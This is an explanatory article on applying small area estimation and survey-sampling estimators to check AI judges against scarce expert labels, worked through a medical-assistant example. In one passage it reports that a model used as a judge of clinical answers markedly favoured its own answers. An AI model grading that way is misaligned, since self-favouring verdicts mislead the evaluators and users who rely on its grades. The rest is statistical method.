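# Validating AI judgments with few labels: methods from small area estimation

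## The problem: many domains, few expert labels

Small area estimation is a branch of survey statistics. It produces estimates for places or groups in which a survey reached only a few people, and measures how far off those estimates may be. Statistical offices use it for incomes in small towns, poverty in counties and vaccination coverage in districts. In the past few years, statisticians and machine learning researchers have begun to apply it to AI systems, where expert labels are similarly scarce.

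An AI judge is a model that grades the outputs of another system. It can grade every output at very low cost, but its grades may be systematically wrong. A label is the costly judgment that the judge replaces, usually an expert's or a user's grade of one output. Evaluators rarely have many labels, and they want to spread them over many domains because the overall score can be good even when the system does badly in one domain. A domain is any group of outputs that needs its own figure, such as a medical specialty, a group of users or a type of task.

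### Why an AI judge needs checking

Much of the evidence on how AI judges differ from experts comes from medicine. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts graded 200 answers each, and a judge built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed matching guidelines. Agreement was fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.649 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the disagreements were systematic. The experts focused on clinically or linguistically important errors, while the judge relied more on overlap with the reference answer's wording and often missed errors that lay elsewhere. Averaging the grades does not cancel out systematic errors like these.

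*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Practising US physicians compared pairs of answers from four systems to questions that other physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering tool. The three general-purpose systems among the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the same pairs. They mostly agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but ranked the others differently. The average rank correlation with the physicians, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which markedly favoured its own answers. Combining the models into a jury gave −0.067. These correlations are coarse because four systems give only six pairs to order. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, which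 its own product won, although it followed a plan agreed with the academic authors. Neither the small number of systems nor OpenEvidence's role easily explains a model's preference for its own answers.

A judge may also share blind spots with the system it grades. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies, 27 of which used models from the GPT family as their only judges. If the system being graded comes from the same family, both may lack the same piece of medical knowledge, and the judge will then pass the resulting error. Only outside labels can expose such an error, yet 13 of the 49 studies used no human experts, and the rest used a median of three.

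Checking a judge once is also not enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites an automated examiner that marked leniently until it was instructed to be stricter, so changing the prompt can change the error. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the best of five judges in an earlier comparison reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper therefore recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, which multiplies the number of labels an evaluator needs.

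### What a label costs

AI judgments cost far less than expert labels. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used a small model, gpt-5-nano, to score 68,371 chatbot responses for about six dollars, or less than a hundredth of a cent per response.

*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) examines whether language models give substantively different answers to the same election question once a user mentions a race or a party. The study made 72 comparisons, each with 186 pairs of answers. In each comparison, people rated 40 pairs for similarity of meaning, with five ratings per pair. This required 14,400 annotations from 5,760 people, who were recruited online and paid about $9 an hour. Nearly four-fifths of the pairs remained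 unlabeled.

Those raters needed no special training, and experts cost far more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours. It also points out that measuring a judge's reliability exactly would require human grades on the full dataset, which is the expense the judge was supposed to remove.

The supply of expert labels depends on how many experts agree to take part, as well as on money. For the comparison of clinical tools, OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 finished. They produced 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions, or about 39 comparisons for each of 30 specialties on average. Four systems form six pairs, so each pair has an average of six or seven comparisons per specialty. Feng and colleagues themselves call the data limited for judging performance within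 any one specialty.

The shortage of expert labels arises on open-ended tasks. Kawano and colleagues distinguish these from verifiable tasks, which have a known answer that a program can check. Grading verifiable tasks is practically free, so the main cost is running the system. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2022 figure of $9,337 in usage fees for putting one model through HELM, a large suite of tests. On open-ended tasks, grading also costs money, and it can be the only cost. For example, last month's conversations with a deployed assistant already exist and only need a qualified person to read them. Some tasks, such as replicating a research paper, are expensive both to run and to grade. The statistical methods apply to both verifiable and open-ended tasks.

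### A medical assistant with three domains

Suppose a medical assistant has given 5,000 answers, and an AI judge has graded each one pass or fail. At five minutes an answer, physicians would need more than 400 hours to grade them all the same way. They have graded 135, picked at random within each domain, which took about eleven hours.

| Domain | Answers | Labels | Physicians passed | Judge passed, same answers | Judge's pass rate, all answers |
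|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 3,000 | 100 | 80 | 86 | 0.86 |
| Cardiology | 1,500 | 25 | 18 | 20 | 0.84 |
| Rare diseases | 500 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 0.82 |

The judge rates the assistant about equally well in every domain, but the physicians' pass rates fall from 0.80 in general medicine to 0.72 in cardiology and 0.50 in rare diseases. If that fall is real, perhaps the assistant should not answer questions about rare diseases at all. But the physicians graded only ten answers about rare diseases, and passing two more would have raised the rate to 0.70.

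### One verdict or a domain's average

Small area estimation addresses whether the figure for a whole domain is right, which matters to whoever decides where the assistant may be used. A patient who received a particular answer needs the judge's verdict on that answer to be right, but small area estimation does not check individual verdicts, so the hospital cannot use it to decide which of the 1,500 cardiology answers to withdraw.

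The two questions can have very different answers. In general medicine, the judge passed 86 of the labelled answers and the physicians passed 80. At best, the judge and physicians disagree on six answers, all of which the judge wrongly passed. At worst, they disagree on 34, with the judge passing all 20 answers that the physicians failed and failing 14 that the physicians passed. Agreement on single verdicts could be anywhere from 66 to 94 per cent, and the judge's pass rate would be six points too high in every case.

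Real data show the same divergence. Kawano and colleagues had a judge predict the satisfaction ratings, from 1 to 100, that users gave to 68,371 chatbot responses. The judge's scores correlated only 0.40 with individual ratings. Across the averages of 63 domains, each a combination of one chatbot model and one type of conversation, the correlation was 0.93. Every domain had at least several hundred responses, enough for the judge's scattered errors in both directions to largely cancel, while errors shared by a domain's responses remained in the average.

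The correlation of 0.93 means that this judge put the domains in nearly the right order, but its averages could be wrong. A judge that scored every response ten points too high would still correlate perfectly with the users. Measuring how far the judge's averages are from the users' averages requires labels.

### The target and the ways to miss it

The assistant's 5,000 answers form what survey statisticians call a finite population, a complete set of units that one could in principle examine one by one. Write $N_i$ for the number of answers in domain $i$, and let $y_{ij}$ equal 1 if a physician would pass answer $j$ in that domain and 0 if not. The target is the domain mean

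$$\theta_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} y_{ij}.$$

For rare diseases, this is the share of the 500 answers that physicians would pass. That share is fixed and is unknown only because nobody has graded all 500. Fuglstad, Li and Wakefield (2021), in *The Two Cultures for Prevalence Mapping*, stress the difference between such a share and the underlying risk in a hypothetical infinite population. Next month's answers are a different population, so applying this month's figure to them requires a further assumption.

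A direct estimate of $\theta_i$ uses only the labels from domain $i$. The plain share of labelled answers that physicians passed is a direct estimate, and so is the corrected estimate, which adjusts the judge's average by the judge's error on the labelled answers. An indirect estimate also uses labels from other domains, on the assumption that the domains have something in common. Rao and Rao (2026), in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*, call a domain a "small area" when its own sample is too small for a reliable direct estimate, however large the domain itself is. Cardiology has 1,500 answers, but with 25 labels it may well be a small area.

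To compare estimates, statisticians imagine drawing the labels again and again from the same answers. Bias is the distance between the average of the resulting estimates and the true mean. Variance is how much the estimates scatter around their own average. The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average squared distance from the truth, and it combines the two:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

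When labels are chosen at random, the plain share is unbiased, so all of its error comes from variance. With $n_i$ labels, that variance is roughly $\theta_i(1-\theta_i)/n_i$, ignoring a slight reduction because the population is finite. Substituting the observed shares for the unknown means gives a typical error (the square root of the variance) of 0.04 in general medicine, 0.09 in cardiology and 0.16 in rare diseases. A conventional 95 per cent interval for rare diseases runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, which is too wide to be of much use.

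The judge's own average has the opposite weakness. It uses no labels, so its variance from label sampling is zero and all of its error is bias. Suppose physicians would pass 0.70 of the rare-disease answers. The judge's average of 0.82 is then off by 0.12, a squared error of 0.014, while the average of ten labels has a variance of 0.021, so the judge's average is the better estimate despite its bias. If physicians would pass only 0.60, the judge's squared error rises to 0.048, against 0.024 for the labels, and the labels give the better estimate. The hospital can't tell which case it is in, because the true mean is what it is trying to estimate.

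With more labels, an estimate from the labels alone can be more accurate than the judge's, even when the judge's error is modest. In general medicine, if the truth is 0.80, the judge's squared error is 0.0036, while the mean of 100 labels has a variance of 0.0016. For the small domains, it makes sense to combine sources and accept some bias wherever the variance falls by more than the square of that bias.

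### Village incomes and Iowa crops

Government statisticians faced this trade-off long before AI judges existed. In the 1970s the US Census Bureau needed income figures for places of fewer than 1,000 inhabitants, for a programme that shared federal revenue with local governments. The 1970 census sample provided a figure for each place, but each was based on few people. The alternative was the county average, which is stable but wrong for any place unlike its county. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot proposed combining the sample figure with a regression prediction, giving the sample figure more weight where it was more precise. The combined figures had smaller average error than either the sample figures or the county averages, and the Bureau adopted them. Rao and Rao still treat this as the basic model for data with one figure per area.

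Demographers had already long used indirect estimates for population counts between censuses. The need for such estimates has since spread well beyond the United States. Fuglstad and colleagues estimated measles vaccination in Nigeria from a 2018 household survey that covered 1,389 clusters of households. The survey was designed to give reliable figures for the country's 36 states and its capital territory. At the next level down, 144 of Nigeria's 774 local government areas had no observations.

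The closest forerunner of using an AI judge is estimating crop area from satellite images. Battese, Harter and Fuller (1988), in *An error-components model for prediction of county crop areas*, estimated the area planted with particular crops in Iowa counties. Satellite images covered each county in full, and software assigned a crop to each pixel, cheaply but with mistakes. Farmers' reports were far more accurate but covered only a few tracts. The statisticians used the tracts with both kinds of data to work out how satellite readings translate into planted area, then applied the result to the whole county. According to USDA NASS, the statistical service of the US Department of Agriculture, estimators of this family had already been producing county crop figures from satellite data since 1982.

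The judge covers every answer as the satellite covers every field, and a few labels serve the same purpose as the farm reports. The parallel is close, but it is weakest for the labels, because a planted area is more or less a matter of fact, whereas two physicians may grade the same answer differently. In both cases, the correction applies to the unchecked part only if the checked part resembles it. For the AI judge, that depends on how the evaluator chose which answers to label.

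## Choosing which outputs to label, and design consistency

The standard way to make the labelled answers resemble the unlabelled ones is to pick them at random. In a probability sample, every answer has a known, nonzero chance of selection, but the chances need not be equal. An evaluator may label one in twenty answers from one group and one in a hundred from another, as long as she records both rates and picks at random within each group.

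### Weighting by the inverse of the selection chance

Suppose users have flagged 300 of the medical assistant's 1,500 cardiology answers as unsatisfactory. Physicians would pass 120 of the flagged answers and 960 of the 1,200 unflagged ones, so the true pass rate is 1,080 out of 1,500, or 0.72. The hospital can have physicians label 25 answers and wants to examine the flagged ones more closely. It randomly draws 15 flagged answers, each with a 1 in 20 chance of selection, and 10 unflagged answers, each with a 1 in 120 chance.

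On average, 6 of the 15 flagged answers and 8 of the 10 others will pass. The plain share is then 14 out of 25, or 0.56, which is too low because flagged answers make up 60 per cent of the labels but only 20 per cent of the domain. To remove this bias, the hospital counts each labelled answer once for every answer it stands for. The 6 flagged passes count 20 times each, which makes 120, and the 8 others count 120 times each, which makes 960. The total of 1,080 matches the true number of passes in the domain.

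This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952. With $\pi_{ij}$ for the chance of labelling answer $j$ in domain $i$, and $S_i$ for the set of labelled answers in that domain, it is

$$\hat\theta_i^{\text{HT}} = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j \in S_i} \frac{y_{ij}}{\pi_{ij}}.$$

Over repeated draws, answer $j$ enters the sum a fraction $\pi_{ij}$ of the time and contributes $y_{ij}/\pi_{ij}$ whenever it does. Its average contribution is therefore $y_{ij}$, and the average of the whole estimate is the true mean. This requires no assumptions about the answers, the judge or why users flag things. But it fails if any answer has zero chance of selection, because that answer can never enter the sum.

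With the closer look, the weighted estimate has a typical error of about 0.10, slightly more than the 0.09 for 25 labels drawn evenly from the whole domain. When all outputs in a domain have the same chance of being chosen for labeling, the weights are equal and the estimator reduces to the plain share. Kawano and colleagues cite a Horvitz-Thompson-type estimator that Pinterest uses to measure how much content violates its policies.

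### Which estimates converge on the truth

An estimate $\hat\theta_i$ for domain $i$ is design-consistent if it converges to the domain's true mean $\theta_i$ as the number of labels in the domain, $n_i$, grows, whether or not any model is right. That is, $\hat\theta_i - \theta_i \to 0$ in probability as $n_i \to \infty$, where the only randomness is in which outputs are drawn for labeling. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is design-consistent.

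The judge's raw average is not design-consistent. It stays at 0.82 for rare diseases whether physicians have graded ten answers or four hundred. The corrected estimate is design-consistent because it adds a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the judge's mean error to the judge's average. A worse judge makes the corrected estimate noisier but does not change the value it converges to. In machine learning, this estimator is guaranteed to be valid however poor the predictions are. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have called this property design consistency since the 1970s. The tuned version of the estimator also has it.

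The smoothed estimate of Fay and Herriot is also design-consistent, although it combines the direct estimate with a regression prediction that may be wrong for a given domain however many labels there are. As the sampling variance of the direct estimate approaches zero, so does the weight on the prediction. This works only if the direct estimate is itself design-consistent. The unweighted cardiology share is not, so smoothing it would give an estimate that converges to 0.56.

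Models fitted to individual labels, such as the Iowa crop model, are riskier. Rao and Rao note that the usual estimator from such a model, the empirical best linear unbiased predictor (EBLUP), ignores the survey weights and is not design-consistent in general. In the cardiology case, a model that treated all 25 labels alike would also drift towards 0.56 as labels accumulated at the same two rates. Adding the flag as a predictor would remove most of the problem, but this fix requires knowing everything that influenced the selection.

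In 2002, Yong You and J. N. K. Rao proposed a repair called the pseudo-EBLUP. It uses the design weights in both the domain's own regression estimate and the prediction from the other domains, then averages the two. Prasad and Rao had already built a weighted, design-consistent estimator for a simpler model in *On robust small area estimation using a simple random effects model*. In simulations by Hidiroglou and You (2016), reported in *Comparison of unit level and area level small area estimators*, the pseudo-EBLUP was clearly more efficient than a Fay-Herriot estimate built on plain weighted means. But Rao and Rao cite later work by Fay, who found that the difference nearly disappears when the Fay-Herriot model starts from a weighted regression estimate. This is useful for AI evaluation because the tuned corrected estimate is a regression estimate of that kind, so an evaluator can smooth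 it without modelling individual grades.

Design consistency does not guarantee an accurate estimate in a domain with ten labels. For example, a rule that reports the judge's average until a domain has 1,000 labels, and the physicians' pass rate after that, is design-consistent. But every domain of the medical assistant has fewer than 1,000 labels, so the rule would return the judge's average in all of them. Design consistency rules out estimators that stay wrong however many labels an evaluator collects. To choose among the rest, she needs to compare their errors at the sample sizes she has.

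### A biased draw from PRISM

Kawano and colleagues also show what happens when an evaluator ignores unequal selection chances. Their rated chatbot responses come from PRISM, a public dataset that also records which responses users chose when continuing a conversation. Users rated the responses they chose 81.7 out of 100 on average, and the others 54.1. Kawano and colleagues sampled chosen responses at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones, then computed unweighted averages for the 63 domains as if every response had been equally likely to be selected. They repeated this 100 times at each of several labelling budgets.

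The distortion sounds mild, and they set it to match the bias of a typical volunteer online panel. Their selection rates imply that people chose about two fifths of all responses but only about a quarter of the labelled ones, which lowers the average rating by nearly four points. This drop does not depend on the number of labels, and in the simulation the bias persisted as the budget grew. The 95 per cent intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so their coverage (how often they contained the truth) fell well below 95 per cent.

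Correcting the estimate with the AI judge's scores removes little of this bias. The judge's scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by only about 5 points, while the users' ratings differed by about 28, so the correction can make up less than a fifth of the shortfall. The correction adds the judge's average error on the labelled responses to its overall average score, and most of the bias remains because that error is not representative of the judge's error on all responses.

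### How much a biased sample is worth

An identity from Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, gives the exact error of a plain average, however the labels were chosen. Let $r_j$ equal 1 if unit $j$ has a label and 0 if not, and let $f = n/N$ be the share of units with labels. The average of the labelled units is the population average of $r_j y_j$ divided by $f$. The covariance of $r$ and $y$ across the population is the average of $r_j y_j$ minus $f\bar y$. Combining the two gives

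$$\bar y_{\text{labelled}} - \bar y = \frac{\text{Cov}(r,y)}{f}.$$

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that equals 1 for a share $f$ of units is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Hence

$$\bar y_{\text{labelled}} - \bar y = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma_y,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between having a label and the grade, and $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the grades. The error depends on how selective the labelling was, what share of the population it reached and how much the grades vary.

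A random sample of size $m$ has a mean squared error of about $\sigma_y^2/m$. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives the number of random labels that would do as well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

In the PRISM demonstration at a 5 per cent budget, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.029. The formula gives $(0.05/0.95)/0.029^2 \approx 63$, so about 3,400 labels were worth roughly 60 random ones for estimating the overall mean. Doubling the budget would not help, because with the same preference for rejected responses, the correlation at 10 per cent rises to about 0.042, and 6,800 labels are still worth about 60 random ones.

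A random draw produces some correlation by chance, typically $1/\sqrt{N-1}$. Across all of PRISM that is about 0.004, so a correlation of 0.029 is well above what chance would typically produce. In a single domain of 1,100 responses, which is about the median size, chance produces about 0.03. At a 5 per cent budget, the bias in such a domain is no larger than the ordinary sampling error, so it would go unnoticed in that domain alone. But sampling errors largely cancel across domains because they go in both directions, while this bias lowers the estimates in nearly all domains.

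Meng's own example comes from the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large pre-election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1 per cent of all eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would give an estimate only about as accurate as one from 400 random answers, a 99.98 per cent reduction in effective sample size. In the survey, Trump's actual share tended to lie further from the conventional 95 per cent interval in states with more voters. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a comment that attributes the paradox to error bars that cover sampling error but not bias. That is right, but adding the bias to the error bars requires knowing $\rho$, which depends on the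 grades of the unlabelled answers.

### Flagged outputs

In deployed systems, an output often reaches a human grader because a user complained, a filter flagged it or a reviewer happened to notice it. Labeling these outputs is useful because experts find more failures per hour, and engineers fixing a fault need examples of it more than they need to know how often it occurs.

Flagged answers can't be used to estimate the overall pass rate. In the cardiology case, physicians would pass 40 per cent of the flagged answers but 72 per cent of all answers. Comparing domains by their flagged answers is also unreliable, because some groups of users may complain more readily than others. A specialist might flag a subtle error that a patient would miss, which would make the specialist's domain look worse.

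An evaluator can serve both purposes by labelling flagged outputs at a known high rate and the rest at a known low rate, as the hospital did with its 25 labels. This gives the engineers failures to study, and the weights keep the estimated pass rate unbiased.

### Hand-picked and model-picked test questions

Evaluators often save money on tests with a fixed set of questions by running only a chosen subset. One approach is to fit a statistical model to the results of earlier AI systems, select the questions that best predict the full score, and infer a new system's score from its answers to those questions. If twenty questions were nearly interchangeable for earlier systems, asking all twenty seems wasteful.

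There is some evidence that choosing questions by a set method beats random selection when the subset is very small. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compares several selection methods on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With 2 per cent of the questions, TinyBenchmarks, a well-known method, missed the full score by 6.2 percentage points on average, while random subsets missed by 8.3. At 20 per cent the errors were 2.3 and 2.4 points, and at 50 per cent the random subsets were slightly better. Averaged over all subset sizes, random selection was off by 3.9 points, which was better than Anchor Points (5.0) and two versions of SparseEval (9.7 and 18.7). The paper's own method, BestRand, had the lowest average error at 2.9.

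A more serious objection is that no method of this kind consistently beats the mean of a random subset once the system under test is more accurate than the systems used to fit the predictor (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025, as reported by Kawano and colleagues). Evaluators of a new frontier model are usually in this position. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, found that reliably ordering two systems of similar accuracy takes a subset so large that random sampling does about as well as the selection methods. None of these methods applies directly to a deployed assistant's recent conversations, because no earlier system has answered the same questions.

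Experts also pick test cases by hand to make sure that a small set covers the situations they consider important. Random draws can miss an important type of case altogether. The usual remedy is stratified sampling, which divides the answers into the types that matter and draws at random within each. This guarantees the coverage the experts want while still giving every answer a known chance of selection.

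### Combining a biased sample with a random one

Many organisations already have thousands of labels from complaints and reviews, and discarding them seems wasteful. These labels are a nonprobability sample, meaning that nobody knows how likely each output was to be selected. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of adding such labels to a random sample.

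One group of methods corrects for selection by estimating each unit's chance of being in the biased sample. The analyst pools the two samples, fits a regression that predicts which sample each unit came from, and weights each unit in the biased sample by the inverse of its estimated chance of inclusion. This assumes that, among units with the same predictor values, selection is unrelated to the outcome. Another group of methods fits a model of the outcome to the biased sample and uses it to predict outcomes for the rest of the population. This assumes that the predictors relate to the outcome in the same way in the sample and in the rest of the population.

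For the test, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues treated 1.5 million Californian census-survey records as the population and estimated the share of people with public health coverage in 281 areas. The random sample had about 7,300 people, an average of 26 per area, and the biased sample had about 74,000. Selection into the biased sample depended partly on income, which the analyst's models did not include. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, for three levels of bias in the overall mean.

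| Method | 3-point bias | 6-point bias | 19-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, direct estimate | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Random sample, model with area effects | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Both samples, weights based on age, race and sex | 1.1 | 2.9 | 28.3 |
| Both samples, weights also based on the outcome | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Biased sample as a prior, discounted when the samples disagree | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

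With a 6-point bias, weighting by demographics alone still gave a slightly smaller error than the random sample with its model. But the 95 per cent intervals from this weighting contained the true value only 44 per cent of the time, and almost never under the most severe bias.

Including the outcome in the weighting model worked much better. This requires the outcome to be recorded in both samples, so that the analyst can see which outcomes the biased sample over-represents. Surveys often don't have the outcome for both samples, but a hospital whose physicians grade both flagged answers and a random sample would. The method's intervals covered the true value 94 per cent of the time under the 6-point bias, but only 77 per cent under the 19-point bias.

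The more cautious method in the last row uses the biased sample to form a starting estimate of the model's coefficients, then gives that estimate less weight the more the two samples' coefficients differ. At worst, it did as well as the model fitted to the random sample alone, so it suits an evaluator who can't tell how biased her complaints are. However, its intervals were somewhat too narrow in the two milder cases.

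These results may not hold with 135 physician labels. The random sample in the simulation was about fifty times larger, and every repair used it to correct the biased sample. Rao and Rao also think that extending the weighting methods to small areas is difficult, especially estimating the methods' error.

### Doubly robust estimation with simulated raters

Sometimes the people who grade are themselves unrepresentative. Crowdworkers may be younger than a chatbot's users, or raters may skip the most disturbing content. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address both problems with persona ratings, for which they prompt an AI judge to answer as a rater of a given age, sex or background. They never use these ratings as labels. The persona rating $\hat Y$ is one input to a model $\hat\mu$ that predicts human ratings, along with the characteristics $W$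 of the rater and the content. A second model estimates weights $\hat\alpha$ that make the available human ratings resemble the target population. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t} \hat\mu(W_i,\hat Y_i) + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s} \hat\alpha_j\,\{Y_j - \hat\mu(W_j,\hat Y_j)\},$$

where the first sum runs over the $N_t$ target cases and the second over the $N_s$ source cases. The weight is zero where a rater gave no rating. The form is that of the corrected estimate, with a fitted prediction in place of the judge's score and estimated weights in place of known ones.

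The estimator is doubly robust, meaning it converges to the truth if either the prediction model or the weighting model is good enough. Valid intervals require the product of the two models' errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{N_t}$, so a good model can make up for a mediocre one, but the condition fails if both are poor. The method also assumes that the same kind of rater would rate the same content the same way in both populations. If crowdworkers and patients of the same age and background judge medical advice differently, for reasons missing from the data, the estimate is biased.

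In tests on DICES, a dataset of human safety ratings of chatbot conversations, Guerdan and colleagues imposed various degrees of mismatch and dropout. Averaged over these conditions, their 95 per cent intervals contained the true mean 86 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent for the tuned corrected estimate, which assumes a random draw. On PRISM conversations the figures were 93 and 0 per cent, but GPT-5 had generated the "human" ratings there, so the test is better evidence about the estimator than about people. Most of these tests also used artificial persona ratings, made by adding controlled error to the ratings that served as the truth. When actual models supplied the persona ratings on DICES, correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5, and the better-correlated models gave better coverage. All the experiments estimated one overall mean,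 so they do not show how the method would perform with 25 labels in a domain.

Avoiding bias is much easier when the evaluator chooses which outputs to label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a two-stage design in which an AI judge rates every item and people then rate a subset, with a sampling probability for each item. If the evaluator sets those probabilities and every selected item gets a human rating, she knows the weights exactly. A doubly robust estimator needs only the weights or the prediction model to be correct, so the prediction model can then be as crude as the judge's own score without biasing the result.

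## Correcting an AI judge with a few labels

The corrected estimate takes the judge's average grade over the whole domain and adds the average of expert grade minus judge grade on a random sample of labelled answers. How much this improves on the labels alone depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the experts'.

### The correction in the medical example

The judge passed 82 per cent of the 500 answers about rare diseases. Of the ten labelled answers, it passed eight and the physicians passed five, so the average error was (5 − 8)/10, or −0.30. Adding this to 0.82 gives a corrected estimate of 0.52. Write $f_{ij}$ for the judge's grade of answer $j$ in domain $i$. When every answer in the domain has the same chance of selection, the corrected estimate is

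$$\hat\theta_i^{\text{C}} = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\in S_i}(y_{ij}-f_{ij}).$$

With unequal chances, the evaluator weights the errors in the second sum by the inverse of each answer's selection chance.

The standard error depends on how much the judge's errors vary from answer to answer, which the totals alone don't show. Suppose the grades show the wrong verdicts in the table below. Each answer that the judge wrongly passed has an error of −1, each answer it wrongly failed has an error of +1, and the rest have an error of 0. Dividing the variance of these errors by the number of labels and taking the square root gives the standard error.

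| Domain | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Average error | Corrected estimate | Standard error | Standard error, labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 8 | 2 | −0.06 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cardiology | 3 | 1 | −0.08 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Rare diseases | 3 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

(The variances here use the usual divisor of $n_i - 1$, which is why labels alone give 0.17 for rare diseases instead of the earlier 0.16.)

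In cardiology, the correction raised the estimate from 0.72 to 0.76. The judge passed 80 per cent of the labelled cardiology answers but 84 per cent of all cardiology answers, which suggests that the physicians happened to label a slightly worse batch than average. In rare diseases, the judge's 500 grades reduced the standard error only from 0.17 to 0.15.

### One estimator with two names

Machine learning researchers call the corrected estimate prediction-powered inference, or PPI, after a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Mozer proves that PPI is the difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. The proof is that the two formulas match term by term. The "rectifier" in PPI is the average error on the labelled units, which survey statisticians call the average residual.

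The tuned version takes one more step. Write $\bar y_n$ and $\bar f_n$ for the experts' and the judge's averages on the labelled answers, and $\bar f_N$ for the judge's average on all of them. The tuned corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the corrected estimate, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves the judge out. PPI++ uses the value that minimises the variance, $\lambda = \text{Cov}(y,f)/\text{Var}(f)$, which is also the slope of a least-squares regression of the experts' grades on the judge's. The generalised regression estimator (GREG) uses the same formula with that slope as its coefficient, so the two are the same estimator. For cardiology the slope is 0.65, and the tuned estimate is 0.72 + 0.65 × 0.04, or about 0.75. GREG can also use auxiliary variables that are not predictions of the grade, such as the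 length of a response.

The two fields make different assumptions about what is random. In a survey, the only random element is which of the 500 rare-disease answers the physicians label. PPI treats the answers themselves as random draws from an unlimited supply, so it estimates the expected pass rate on answers of that kind, not the share of these 500 that pass.

This difference affects the role of the unlabelled answers. In a survey they complete the population, so the judge's average over all answers is a known constant. With $S_e^2$ for the variance of the judge's errors across the domain, the variance of the corrected estimate is

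$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S_e^2}{n}.$$

In PPI the unlabelled answers are themselves a sample, which adds some uncertainty to the judge's average. The variance is then

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the judge's errors and grades. For rare diseases, the survey formula lowers the variance by 2 per cent and the PPI formula raises it by about 1 per cent, so the choice hardly changes the standard error.

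Even with randomly chosen labels, the correction may be wrong if one version of the judge graded the labelled answers and a later version graded the others. Mozer warns that providers often update their models without notice. The evaluator can avoid this error by running the new version on the labelled answers too, which requires no new labels.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake called double-dipping, which is using the same labels to train the predictor and to correct it. The predictor's errors then look smaller than they are on fresh data, which made confidence intervals too narrow in the paper's tests on housing prices. An evaluator who keeps rewording the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with her 135 labels would have the same problem, and would need fresh labels for the correction.

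### What one label is worth

The variance formulas show when a judge is worth using. Ignoring the small terms in $N$, the corrected estimate has a variance of $\sigma_e^2/n$, where

$$\sigma_e^2 = \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(y,f).$$

The labels alone give a variance of $\sigma_y^2/n$, so the untuned correction helps only if the judge's errors vary less than the labels do. The average error doesn't matter. If a judge scored every response ten points too high, its errors would not vary, and a single label would correct it perfectly. Rearranging the condition shows that the untuned correction helps when the slope from regressing $y$ on $f$, $\text{Cov}(y,f)/\sigma_f^2$, is above $1/2$.

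Tuning replaces $f$ with $\lambda f$, which makes the variance of the errors $\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(y,f) + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2$. This is smallest at $\lambda^* = \text{Cov}(y,f)/\sigma_f^2$. Substituting that value gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) \approx \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

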